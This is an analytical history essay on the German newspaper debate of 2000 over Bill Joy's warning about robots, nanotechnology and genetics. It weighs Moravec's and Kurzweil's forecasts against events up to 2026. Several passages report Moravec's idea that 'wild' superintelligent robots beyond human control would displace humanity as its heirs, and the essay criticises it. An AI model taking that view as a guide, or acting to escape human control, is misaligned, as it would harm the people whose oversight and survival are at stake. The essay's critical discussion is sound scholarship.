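This is the most original thing Schirrmacher wrote in the campaign, and a literary critic was well placed to write it. It explains why a group of engineers found certain machines worth building or fearing, but not why they disagreed, since Joy and Freitas had watched the same programme and reached opposite conclusions about what to do. The origin of an idea also does not determine whether it is true, so what Freitas watched as a boy has no bearing on whether the heat calculation is right. Schirrmacher did not claim otherwise, but his article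 about childhood heroes gave FAZ readers little help in judging who was right.

### Moravec's arithmetic

FAZ readers learned about Moravec mostly from other people. *Publications*, Moravec's own list of his work, includes translations in several German magazines but nothing in the FAZ. His only new essay of 2000 to appear in German, "Ripples and Puddles", was published on Edge in July and in the online magazine Telepolis in November. Two other papers from the period explain the forecasts that had alarmed Joy, though neither is a reply to him.

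In *Rise of the Robots*, written for Scientific American in December 1999, Moravec estimated the computing power needed to match the human brain. He started from the retina, the part of the nervous system he thought he could best compare with a computer. Its circuits detect edges and movement in about a million small regions of the image, about ten times a second in each, or 10 million detections a second in total. He knew from his work on robot vision that an efficient program needs at least 100 instructions for each detection. Matching the retina therefore takes a billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second). The brain weighs about 75,000 times as much as the retina's processing layer, so he multiplied by that ratio to get 75 million MIPS for the brain, which he rounded to 100 million.

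Moravec put the gap between a typical personal computer and a brain at a factor of a million or more, which is about 20 doublings in computer power. Closing it would take about 20 years at the yearly doubling he reported for the 1990s, 30 years at the 1980s pace of one doubling every 18 months, and 40 years at the earlier pace of one every two years. In 1999 he expected it to take 30 or 40 years "at the present pace", longer than the 20 or so that his own figures imply. A year later, in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, Moravec (2000) said two or three decades.

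The weakest step is from retina to brain, which Moravec himself called "a risky extrapolation". It assumes that a gram of brain does about as much computing as a gram of retina, and that a program can replace the tissue without imitating each cell. Kurzweil counted connections between neurons instead and got about 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second, 200 times Moravec's figure. This difference matters little if computing power grows exponentially, because a factor of 200 is fewer than eight doublings.

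Moravec expected robots to repeat the evolution of animals in four generations, at about ten million times the speed. He dated the first generation to 2010 and the last to 2040, and Brödner, citing Moravec's book, reports that the generations would arrive ten years apart.

| Generation | Date | Power in MIPS | Comparable animal | What the robot can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2010 | 5,000 | Lizard | Simple chores, following a fixed program |
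| Second | 2020 | 100,000 | Mouse | Learn from success and failure |
| Third | 2030 | 5 million | Monkey | Rehearse actions in a simulated world |
| Fourth | 2040 | 100 million | Human | Reason in the abstract |

### Robots as heirs

Moravec thought such robots could displace people from existence "rather quickly". This alarmed him less than it did others because he saw the machines as humanity's "mind children", and parents give their children every advantage and then make way for them. He thought people could probably first arrange a comfortable retirement by building "tame" superintelligences to look after them for a while, but that the future belonged to "wild" ones beyond human control.

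The comparison breaks down because parents would die whether or not they had children, whereas the robots would displace people who could otherwise have gone on living and having children of their own. It is also unclear what the robots would inherit. Moravec thought they would embody humanity's best chance of a long future, but by his own account nobody could constrain the wild ones, so nobody could ensure that they valued anything people value. Joy had written in his essay that the robots would "in no sense be our children". If Searle was right that machines cannot be conscious, the robots could not enjoy whatever they inherited.

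Moravec also argued that the choice did not exist. In the Stanford talk he took up Joy's point that the new technologies need no special materials and work on a small scale, and concluded that the chance of stopping them was "essentially zero". Any company that improved a process slightly would grow at a competitor's expense. He recalled a slogan from American industry in the 1980s, "automate, emigrate, or evaporate". Competition explains why no company will stop alone, but a law that binds all competitors would remove the disadvantage of stopping. Such a law would have to cover other countries too, and Joy had not shown how to achieve that.

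Brooks expected a less sharp break with the present because he thought people already depended irreversibly on artificial intelligence for translations, web searches and credit checks. Gelernter's manifesto was mostly about replacing computer files and folders with a chronological stream of documents, and it had little to do with the dangers Joy described.

### The forecasts in 2026

The hardware Moravec predicted arrived early. In 1999 his example of a current machine was a $1,600 Apple laptop that ran about 500 million instructions a second. In 2022 Nvidia began selling a graphics card, also for about $1,600, that performs some 80 trillion arithmetic operations a second, close to the 100 trillion instructions a second he estimated for a human brain. Operations and instructions are not quite the same, but the difference is small compared with the growth, which amounts to one doubling every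 16 months.

Kurzweil's hardware forecast was less accurate, at least by his own measure. He expected a $1,000 computer to match his higher figure for the brain by about 2020. A good $700 graphics card at that time performed about 30 trillion operations a second, less than 1/600 of that figure. Brödner suspected that Kurzweil meant the number of switching elements on a processor, which was expected to exceed the brain's 100 billion neurons by 2020. Apple sold a processor with 114 billion transistors in 2022, but a transistor does far less than a neuron.

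Kurzweil was right about biological replicators. In 2002 researchers in New York built a working poliovirus from pieces of DNA they had ordered by mail. Nobody has built a self-replicating nanotechnological machine, though the decade he forecast for it has three years left. His boldest forecast, that the twenty-first century would bring 20,000 years of progress at the current rate, cannot be checked, because progress has no unit. The figure is also generous. If the rate of progress doubles every decade, the total reaches 20,000 only when each decade is counted at the rate reached by its end, and continuous growth gives about 15,000.

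Moravec accurately predicted a vacuum cleaner low enough to fit under furniture that would map the house and return to a dock to recharge and empty itself. Shops now sell many of these. The general-purpose household robot he expected in 2010 did not appear that year, and companies were only beginning to sell such machines to households in the mid-2020s.

More surprisingly, the abilities came in a different order than Moravec predicted. He expected robots to master chores, learning and simulation before abstract reasoning, but by 2026 AI systems without bodies were proving new theorems and writing software, while robots still struggled with unfamiliar kitchens. He could have anticipated this from his own account of evolution. He had explained that people find seeing and moving easy because their ancestors practised for hundreds of millions of years, and find calculation hard because it is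 new. By that reasoning, the recently evolved skills should be easier to give a machine. He was right that greater computing power would bring greater abilities, which many of his critics had denied.

### Yudkowsky's change of mind

The youngest contributor Schirrmacher recruited was Eliezer Yudkowsky, a 20-year-old research fellow at the new Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. In *Article to appear in FAZ tomorrow*, Yudkowsky (2000) told a mailing list on 30 August that the FAZ would print his "Transhuman AI and the Singularity" the next day. Prengel (2000) replied to congratulate him on getting into Germany's most important daily. Both messages were sent the day before the planned publication, so they show that the FAZ had accepted the article but not that it ran on time.

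Yudkowsky and Kurzweil meant different things by progress. In a letter to a programmers' magazine that March, which Yudkowsky (2001) later reposted to a mailing list, he objected to a columnist's use of "Singularity" for the rapid pace of technical change. To him, the word meant the creation of minds more intelligent than human ones. Such a mind could improve its own design, and the improved version could then improve it further and more effectively. This argument does not depend on a trend in computing power or a predicted date, so the errors in Kurzweil's and Moravec's timetables do not weaken it.

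In 2000 Yudkowsky wanted superintelligent AI to be built as soon as possible, because he assumed that a sufficiently intelligent mind would work out what was right and act on it. Within a few years he had decided that this was a serious mistake, because a mind can be extremely good at reaching its goals whatever they are. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), a book of his arguments with the economist Robin Hanson, introduces him as the leading researcher on "Friendly AI", the attempt to build a superintelligent mind with safe goals. He later lost hope that anyone would manage this in time. In 2025 he and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which calls for an international halt to the development of superintelligent AI. The FAZ had invited him as an enthusiast, but he had come to support relinquishing one technology, for reasons that owe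 little to Joy.

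## German criticism and the debate's later influence

Unlike the American technologists, who argued with Joy, his German critics argued at least as much with the FAZ, asking why it covered robots and nanotechnology in its culture section.

### A conservative paper in search of attention

Hermes, writing in August 2000, thought the campaign was partly Schirrmacher's private hobby, but he also tried to explain why a conservative newspaper would suddenly embrace technology. In his view, the Feuilleton depended on culture wars. After the historians' dispute and a campaign against political correctness in the early 1990s, it had run short of dangerous ideas and become rather liberal, even printing clear defences of gay marriage. He also thought the internet and other new outlets were forcing respectable dailies to compete for attention by presenting themselves as rebellious.

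His best evidence is the FAZ's return to the old German spelling on 1 August 2000, a year after it adopted the reformed one. Many writers joined its campaign. The FAZ started two unrelated disputes in one summer, so it probably sought controversy. But a wish for attention doesn't explain why it chose this subject, since other subjects would have attracted attention more easily than Moore's law.

Hermes also accused the FAZ of passing off an old discussion as new. German-speaking artists and critics had argued about these questions throughout the 1990s, for instance at the Hamburg exhibition "Posthuman" in 1993 and at an Ars Electronica festival on genetic art and artificial life. He objected to the lack of any reference to Donna Haraway, the American theorist who had claimed high-tech scenarios for feminism. Others also complained that the discussion was old. On the day of the manifesto,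 the online magazine Telepolis published a reply by Niels Werber whose title means "Kissed awake: the FAZ discovers the new media". In September Stalder (2000), in *The Age of Spiritual Machines (Review)*, wrote that the Feuilleton's "slumber must have been very deep indeed" and found it sad that Kurzweil's book, of all books, had alerted it to the cultural side of technology.

Von Lucke, in the Blätter für deutsche und internationale Politik, concedes that Schirrmacher took over a discussion already under way, but does not think this makes the campaign less important. This is probably the best assessment. The exhibitions show that Schirrmacher was wrong to call Europe silent, but few FAZ readers will have learned about nanotechnology from them.

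Kurzweil had forecast that many of the leading artists would be machines by 2029. Hermes's article asked what would be left for art, or for writing about art, if people were about to become marginal. Hermes argued that irony and critical distance would then survive only as a playground for superfluous humans, and that the Feuilleton, the FAZ's culture section, would be advertising its own abolition. One could reply that such a forecast gives art critics an excellent reason to examine it, but Hermes's complaint was that the FAZ had admired it without doing so.

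Hermes calls Joy a Wired author and Kurzweil a Sun employee, though it was Joy who worked at Sun. He treats both as members of the new elite that the FAZ kept invoking. He notes that Joy's essay is dystopian but never mentions that Joy wanted research to stop, a demand that fits badly with what Hermes calls a hysterical affirmation of high technology.

### Brödner on what machines can do

Brödner, who worked at a research institute for labour and technology in Gelsenkirchen, was glad to see technology discussed in the Feuilleton but appalled by the standard of the discussion. He began with failed forecasts, such as the 1958 prediction by Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of artificial intelligence, that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would discover and prove an important new theorem. Neither happened in time, and Brödner expected Kurzweil's promises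 to fail too.

Both of Simon and Newell's predictions came true, but decades late. A computer beat the world chess champion in 1997. Another program had proved the Robbins conjecture, an open problem in algebra, in 1996, and by 2026 AI systems were proving theorems of undisputed importance. Brödner's list of missed deadlines was good evidence against Kurzweil's timetable, but much weaker evidence that such machines would never be built.

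Brödner's technical diagnosis was accurate for 2001. Programs that manipulate symbols by rules did well at chess, proofs and other neatly structured problems, but badly at common sense and natural language. Neural networks, which learn from examples, recognised patterns but failed at logic. Kurzweil proposed combining these methods with evolutionary algorithms, and Brödner complained that Kurzweil never explained how to connect such different kinds of software.

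Engineers have since found ways to use neural networks for tasks that require logic. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program that combined neural networks with a search through possible moves, beat one of the world's best Go players. In July 2025 neural networks from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which handled language and logic together, each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad and wrote their proofs in ordinary language. Brödner had also listed the telephone that interprets between languages among Kurzweil's unproven claims. Kurzweil had expected it by 2009, and ordinary smartphones began to offer this in 2024.

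Brödner's central claim was that faster hardware does not by itself produce any more intelligence. When Dertouzos raised the same objection, Kurzweil replied that machines were already "getting smarter". A stronger reply is that neural networks of the general kind Brödner knew later improved enormously, once engineers could train much larger ones on much more data, which required faster chips. Engineers also needed better designs, so Brödner was right that faster hardware was not enough by itself. But he was wrong to infer that forecasts of computing power were almost no help in predicting future intelligence.

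Brödner's argument about nanotechnology was stronger. He wrote that Drexler's descriptions of self-replicating nanocomputers were too vague about how they would work and be made for anyone to judge whether they were feasible, and that Joy had adopted them without adding anything. This criticism is still fair, but it does not address Joy's fear of an engineered plague, and Brödner hardly discusses genetics.

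Brödner also wrote that moratoria had never held up the growth of knowledge. In 1974, however, biologists paused certain gene-splicing experiments, and the following year they agreed on safety rules for resuming them. The pause was short, so it is only slight evidence against his claim, but it shows that a moratorium can achieve something without stopping a science permanently.

### Brödner on meaning

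Brödner's other objection was philosophical. He asked how to get from physics to semantics, that is, how a brain gives its patterns of electrical activity a meaning that suits the situation, and how it becomes conscious. He argued that a computer does not understand a sentence just because it can turn speech into text.

Part of this can be tested. Translation programs now usually choose the sense of an ambiguous word that fits its context. This does not show whether the word means anything to the program, or whether the program feels anything. The mathematical results of 2025 and 2026 do not affect this objection, because a proof is equally valid whether or not the prover is conscious. Gelernter (2015) took a similar view in the Süddeutsche Zeitung, arguing that most philosophers and scientists long for a mind that only thinks and has nothing to do with feeling or being, and have mistaken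 this wish for the truth.

If Brödner and Gelernter are right, their argument seriously undermines Kurzweil's hope of scanning a brain and loading its contents onto a machine, because the copy might experience nothing. It barely affects Joy's warning, which never depended on machines being conscious.

Brödner considered the debate a public nuisance because the FAZ gave prophets of salvation and doom the widest possible space without adequate opposition. Schirrmacher's report on Freitas's reply to Joy was hardly the opposition Brödner had in mind, since Freitas took the possibility of runaway replicators for granted. Brödner wanted people from several disciplines to discuss what was desirable as well as what was feasible, and he recommended a recent Der Spiegel article on consciousness as a model.

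This charge is largely justified, though the experts he preferred would also have got some things wrong. His reading list included Hubert Dreyfus's *What Computers Can't Do*. Dreyfus's case against rule-based programs has held up well, but readers who took the title literally would have been poorly prepared for what neural networks later did.

### Halfmann on who selects a technology

Halfmann, a sociologist of technology in Dresden, considered the forecasts most useful as evidence about the people who made them. He argued that scientists look for what they do not yet know and so cannot know the future. But the public wants certainty from scientists, chiefly in the form of technology that works, and scientists are tempted to supply it. A forecast therefore shows how its maker thinks society works now. Halfmann found in Joy and Kurzweil the Enlightenment idea that society is made up of people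 and has humanity at its centre, and machines might one day displace humanity from that position.

Halfmann rejects this picture, following a theory associated with the German sociologist Niklas Luhmann, in which society consists of communications such as orders, contracts, payments and court judgments. A company, for example, still exists while its employees are asleep and after all of them have retired or died, so it cannot simply be those people. Individuals take part in society only in particular roles, such as patient, pupil or worker. A machine might take over some tasks, or even some roles, but humanity has no central place in society for it to seize. Courts, companies and families would decide whether a robot could make a contract or count as a member of a family.

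Halfmann used the same reasoning to answer Joy's fear of replication. He compared new inventions to mutations. Far too many appear for all to survive, and markets, laws, industrial standards and moral attitudes select a few. A nanorobot would have to pass these tests, and copying itself quickly would not help it. He added that robots and people would not compete for food, since "some consume electricity, the others beef steaks".

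This is a useful correction to Kurzweil, who described the rise of computers as an inevitable stage of evolution. Stalder thought such talk let engineers take credit for a technology while disclaiming responsibility for it. Halfmann locates the decisions in society but puts no one in charge of them. In his theory, nobody's intentions steer society as a whole, so it is unclear who could act on a warning.

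The argument fails as a reply to the danger of accident or attack. The "love bug" virus of May 2000 stopped computers around the world without passing a market test or satisfying a regulator. An engineered disease could also spread without customers if people were susceptible to it. Freitas had taken seriously the possibility of "biovorous" nanorobots, which would eat living things, including people. Halfmann mentions them only in a parenthesis, as something that dystopians whisper about.

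Halfmann's best defence would be that selection begins before anything escapes, because laboratories need money, staff and permission. This is true of large programmes and close to Meselson's view of germ weapons. Such selection offers little protection against a small group that needs none of these things, or against a government that wants the weapon.

The theory applies better to slow displacement, but even there it is not very reassuring. In Moravec's forecast, companies adopt robots because competition rewards them for it, so the market selects the technology that squeezes people out. Halfmann expected even advanced nanorobots to play only minor supporting roles. He admitted that this too was a forecast, and ended with a saying of the football coach Franz Beckenbauer, "Schau'n wir mal" ("let's wait and see"). Waiting is reasonable when a technology spreads slowly enough for people to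 change their minds, but Joy was worried about technologies that might spread too fast for that.

### Other voices in the press

Some German papers welcomed the campaign. Edge's *The Victory of the Third Culture (Der Sieg der dritten Kultur)* (2000), a translation from the weekly Die Woche, argued that politics had seemed to decide everything during the Cold War, but that gene patents and the internet would now help to decide the human future, and a classical education was no longer enough to understand them. The article was less enthusiastic about Kurzweil, whose forecasts it attributed to love of "one's own calculator". A profile of Brockman from the Berliner Zeitung's magazine, also translated by Edge (2000), makes almost the same judgment, and the two articles overlap so much that they count as one opinion.

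Alan Posener was less friendly in the daily Die Welt on 20 November. In an article that Edge published in translation as *How the slogan "The Third Culture" has become a runaway success* (2000), he pointed out that Brockman had reversed the meaning of "third culture". The British novelist and physicist C. P. Snow had hoped for one in which scientists and literary people would talk to each other, while Brockman's scientists bypassed the literary people. Posener thought this left science ignorant of its own history and assumptions, which a Feuilleton was well placed to explain.

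He also reported that Schirrmacher had changed his argument after criticism within the FAZ, and now justified the series by the dangers of technology. The emphasis may have changed, but danger was not a new theme in November, since Joy's essay had appeared two weeks after the manifesto. Posener quoted Brockman as saying that Schirrmacher's third culture was not his own. Brockman wrote to the paper that the remark was quoted out of context and that he admired the campaign.

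In his Dallas article for the Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung (2000), Schirrmacher granted that Joy, Kurzweil, Venter and Freitas had a "Bohemian outlandishness" that Germans barely understood, but he praised their courage in taking intellectual risks.

The Dutch media critic Geert Lovink raised an objection that neither Schirrmacher nor Joy had considered. In *Technology, the double-edged sword*, where he introduced the exchange between Kurzweil and Dertouzos to a mailing list, Lovink (2001) asked why a possible future technology aroused such passion in the United States when companies and governments were already taking over the internet with little protest. "Can only the future and past be full of horror, not the present?" he wrote. Within a decade Schirrmacher had turned to Lovink's subject.

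### Schirrmacher after 2001

Schirrmacher's next bestseller, *Das Methusalem-Komplott* (2004), was about old age and predicted a war between the generations. It sold more than a million copies in Germany. As in 2000, he made an alarming forecast and the FAZ ran supporting articles for months. He expected the real shock between 2010 and 2020. In 2014, von Lucke called the prediction a horror vision unrelated to reality.

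*Payback* (2009) returned to computers, but the danger it described was already present. Schirrmacher described himself as distracted and forgetful, unable to tell which information mattered, and caught in a Darwinian race between human and computer. In *The Age of the Informavore*, a conversation with Brockman that year, he developed the idea of people as creatures that forage for information. He thought computers were repeating three nineteenth-century ideas inside the individual: Taylorism, the time-and-motion management of factory work, through multitasking; Marxism through free content; and Darwinism through search algorithms. *Ego* (2013) argued that strategists who had used game theory in the Cold War later took it to Wall Street, where it turned people into the selfish calculators that the theory assumes.

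In his later books, Schirrmacher fears that people will hand over control of their lives a little at a time because machines are convenient. This is close to the gradual dependence Joy had found in Kaczynski's writing. Schirrmacher may have taken the idea from Joy's essay, which he had printed, but it was common enough by 2009 for him to have found it in many places. Von Lucke, who traces the theme through the later books, does not connect it to the essay.

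Schirrmacher's politics also changed. In 2002 he still put his hopes in free markets, but in 2011 he wrote that he was beginning to think the left was right. The FAZ's technology coverage changed too. A German commentary reproduced in Edge's *The Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung* (2010) called the paper the "central organ" of the nerds and cited its articles by Frank Rieger of the Chaos Computer Club, an association of hackers. In October 2011 the Sunday edition printed several pages of machine code from spyware used by the German police, which the club had analysed. The pages were as unreadable as the genome the paper had printed earlier, but they documented state surveillance of citizens. In 2014 the FAZ ran a long debate on American surveillance and the power of Google, and it was still going on when Schirrmacher died that June, aged 54.

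The obituaries credited Schirrmacher with transforming the Feuilleton. Jens Jessen wrote in Die Zeit that there was a Feuilleton before Schirrmacher and one after him, and three writers at the Süddeutsche Zeitung called his persistence in pursuing a subject unique. Jessen and one of the Süddeutsche writers, Gustav Seibt, had left the FAZ in disputes with him, so their praise deserves some weight even though obituaries flatter. An English obituary preserved by News Sniffer went further, saying that his efforts to understand Silicon Valley often outstripped those of its cheerleaders. That may be true of his last years, but it is hard to say of his work in May 2000, when he got Myhrvold's arithmetic wrong.

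The debate's most tangible legacy is the German press's use of material from Edge, which the FAZ began in 2000. Perlentaucher's *John Brockman*, a file of summaries from the German press, records that the FAZ and later the Süddeutsche had articles from Edge translated. In 2007 the Süddeutsche's Andrian Kreye reported from Brockman's country house in Connecticut, where six scientists were discussing genetics, and in 2019 his paper printed a warning by the computer scientist Anca Dragan about increasingly capable AI that does not understand human nature. Nobody has shown whether other papers copied the FAZ or would have found Edge anyway.

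The slogan "third culture" faded sooner. When Perlentaucher's editors mentioned it in 2011, they added "who remembers?" In 2019 the critic Evgeny Morozov, one of Brockman's own authors, attacked Edge for taking money from Jeffrey Epstein and called the third culture a shield for business interests. In October 2025 the FAZ itself printed a very critical article by the media scholar Martin Müller, who described Edge as a "counter-canon" that promised to settle questions from the humanities with concepts from natural science. These attacks concern Brockman's network and have no bearing on whether Joy was right.

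### Joy's essay a quarter of a century later

English-language discussion of Joy's essay has outlasted the German debate about it. In *'Why the Future Doesn't Need Us,' a quarter century later*, the American policy writer Pethokoukis treats the essay's publication as the symbolic end of 1990s optimism. He notes that the essay keeps resurfacing on social media, most recently in a post by the head of the start-up investor Y Combinator. He thinks Joy's nanomachines are still science fiction, gene editing looks more promising than frightening, and AI has only recently become powerful enough for a serious debate about whether the future needs us, at least as workers.

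He is right about nanomachines. The verdict on genetics is too quick, because a technology can be both promising and dangerous, and we can avoid a rare catastrophe for a long time by luck. If the chance of an engineered plague were 1 per cent a year, there would still be a 79 per cent chance of getting through 24 years without one.

Pethokoukis also suggests that Joy may have helped bring about what he wanted. The American government's nanotechnology programme funded new materials and coatings and never pursued Drexler's molecular machines, possibly because of fears like Joy's. Clinton had announced the programme in January 2000, before the essay appeared, so Joy cannot have shaped the original plan, though he may have influenced what followed. In 2003 Smalley accused Drexler of frightening children with stories about self-replicating robots, which suggests that some chemists saw the scare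 as a threat to their field. But Smalley also believed such robots were impossible, which for a chemist was reason enough not to fund them.
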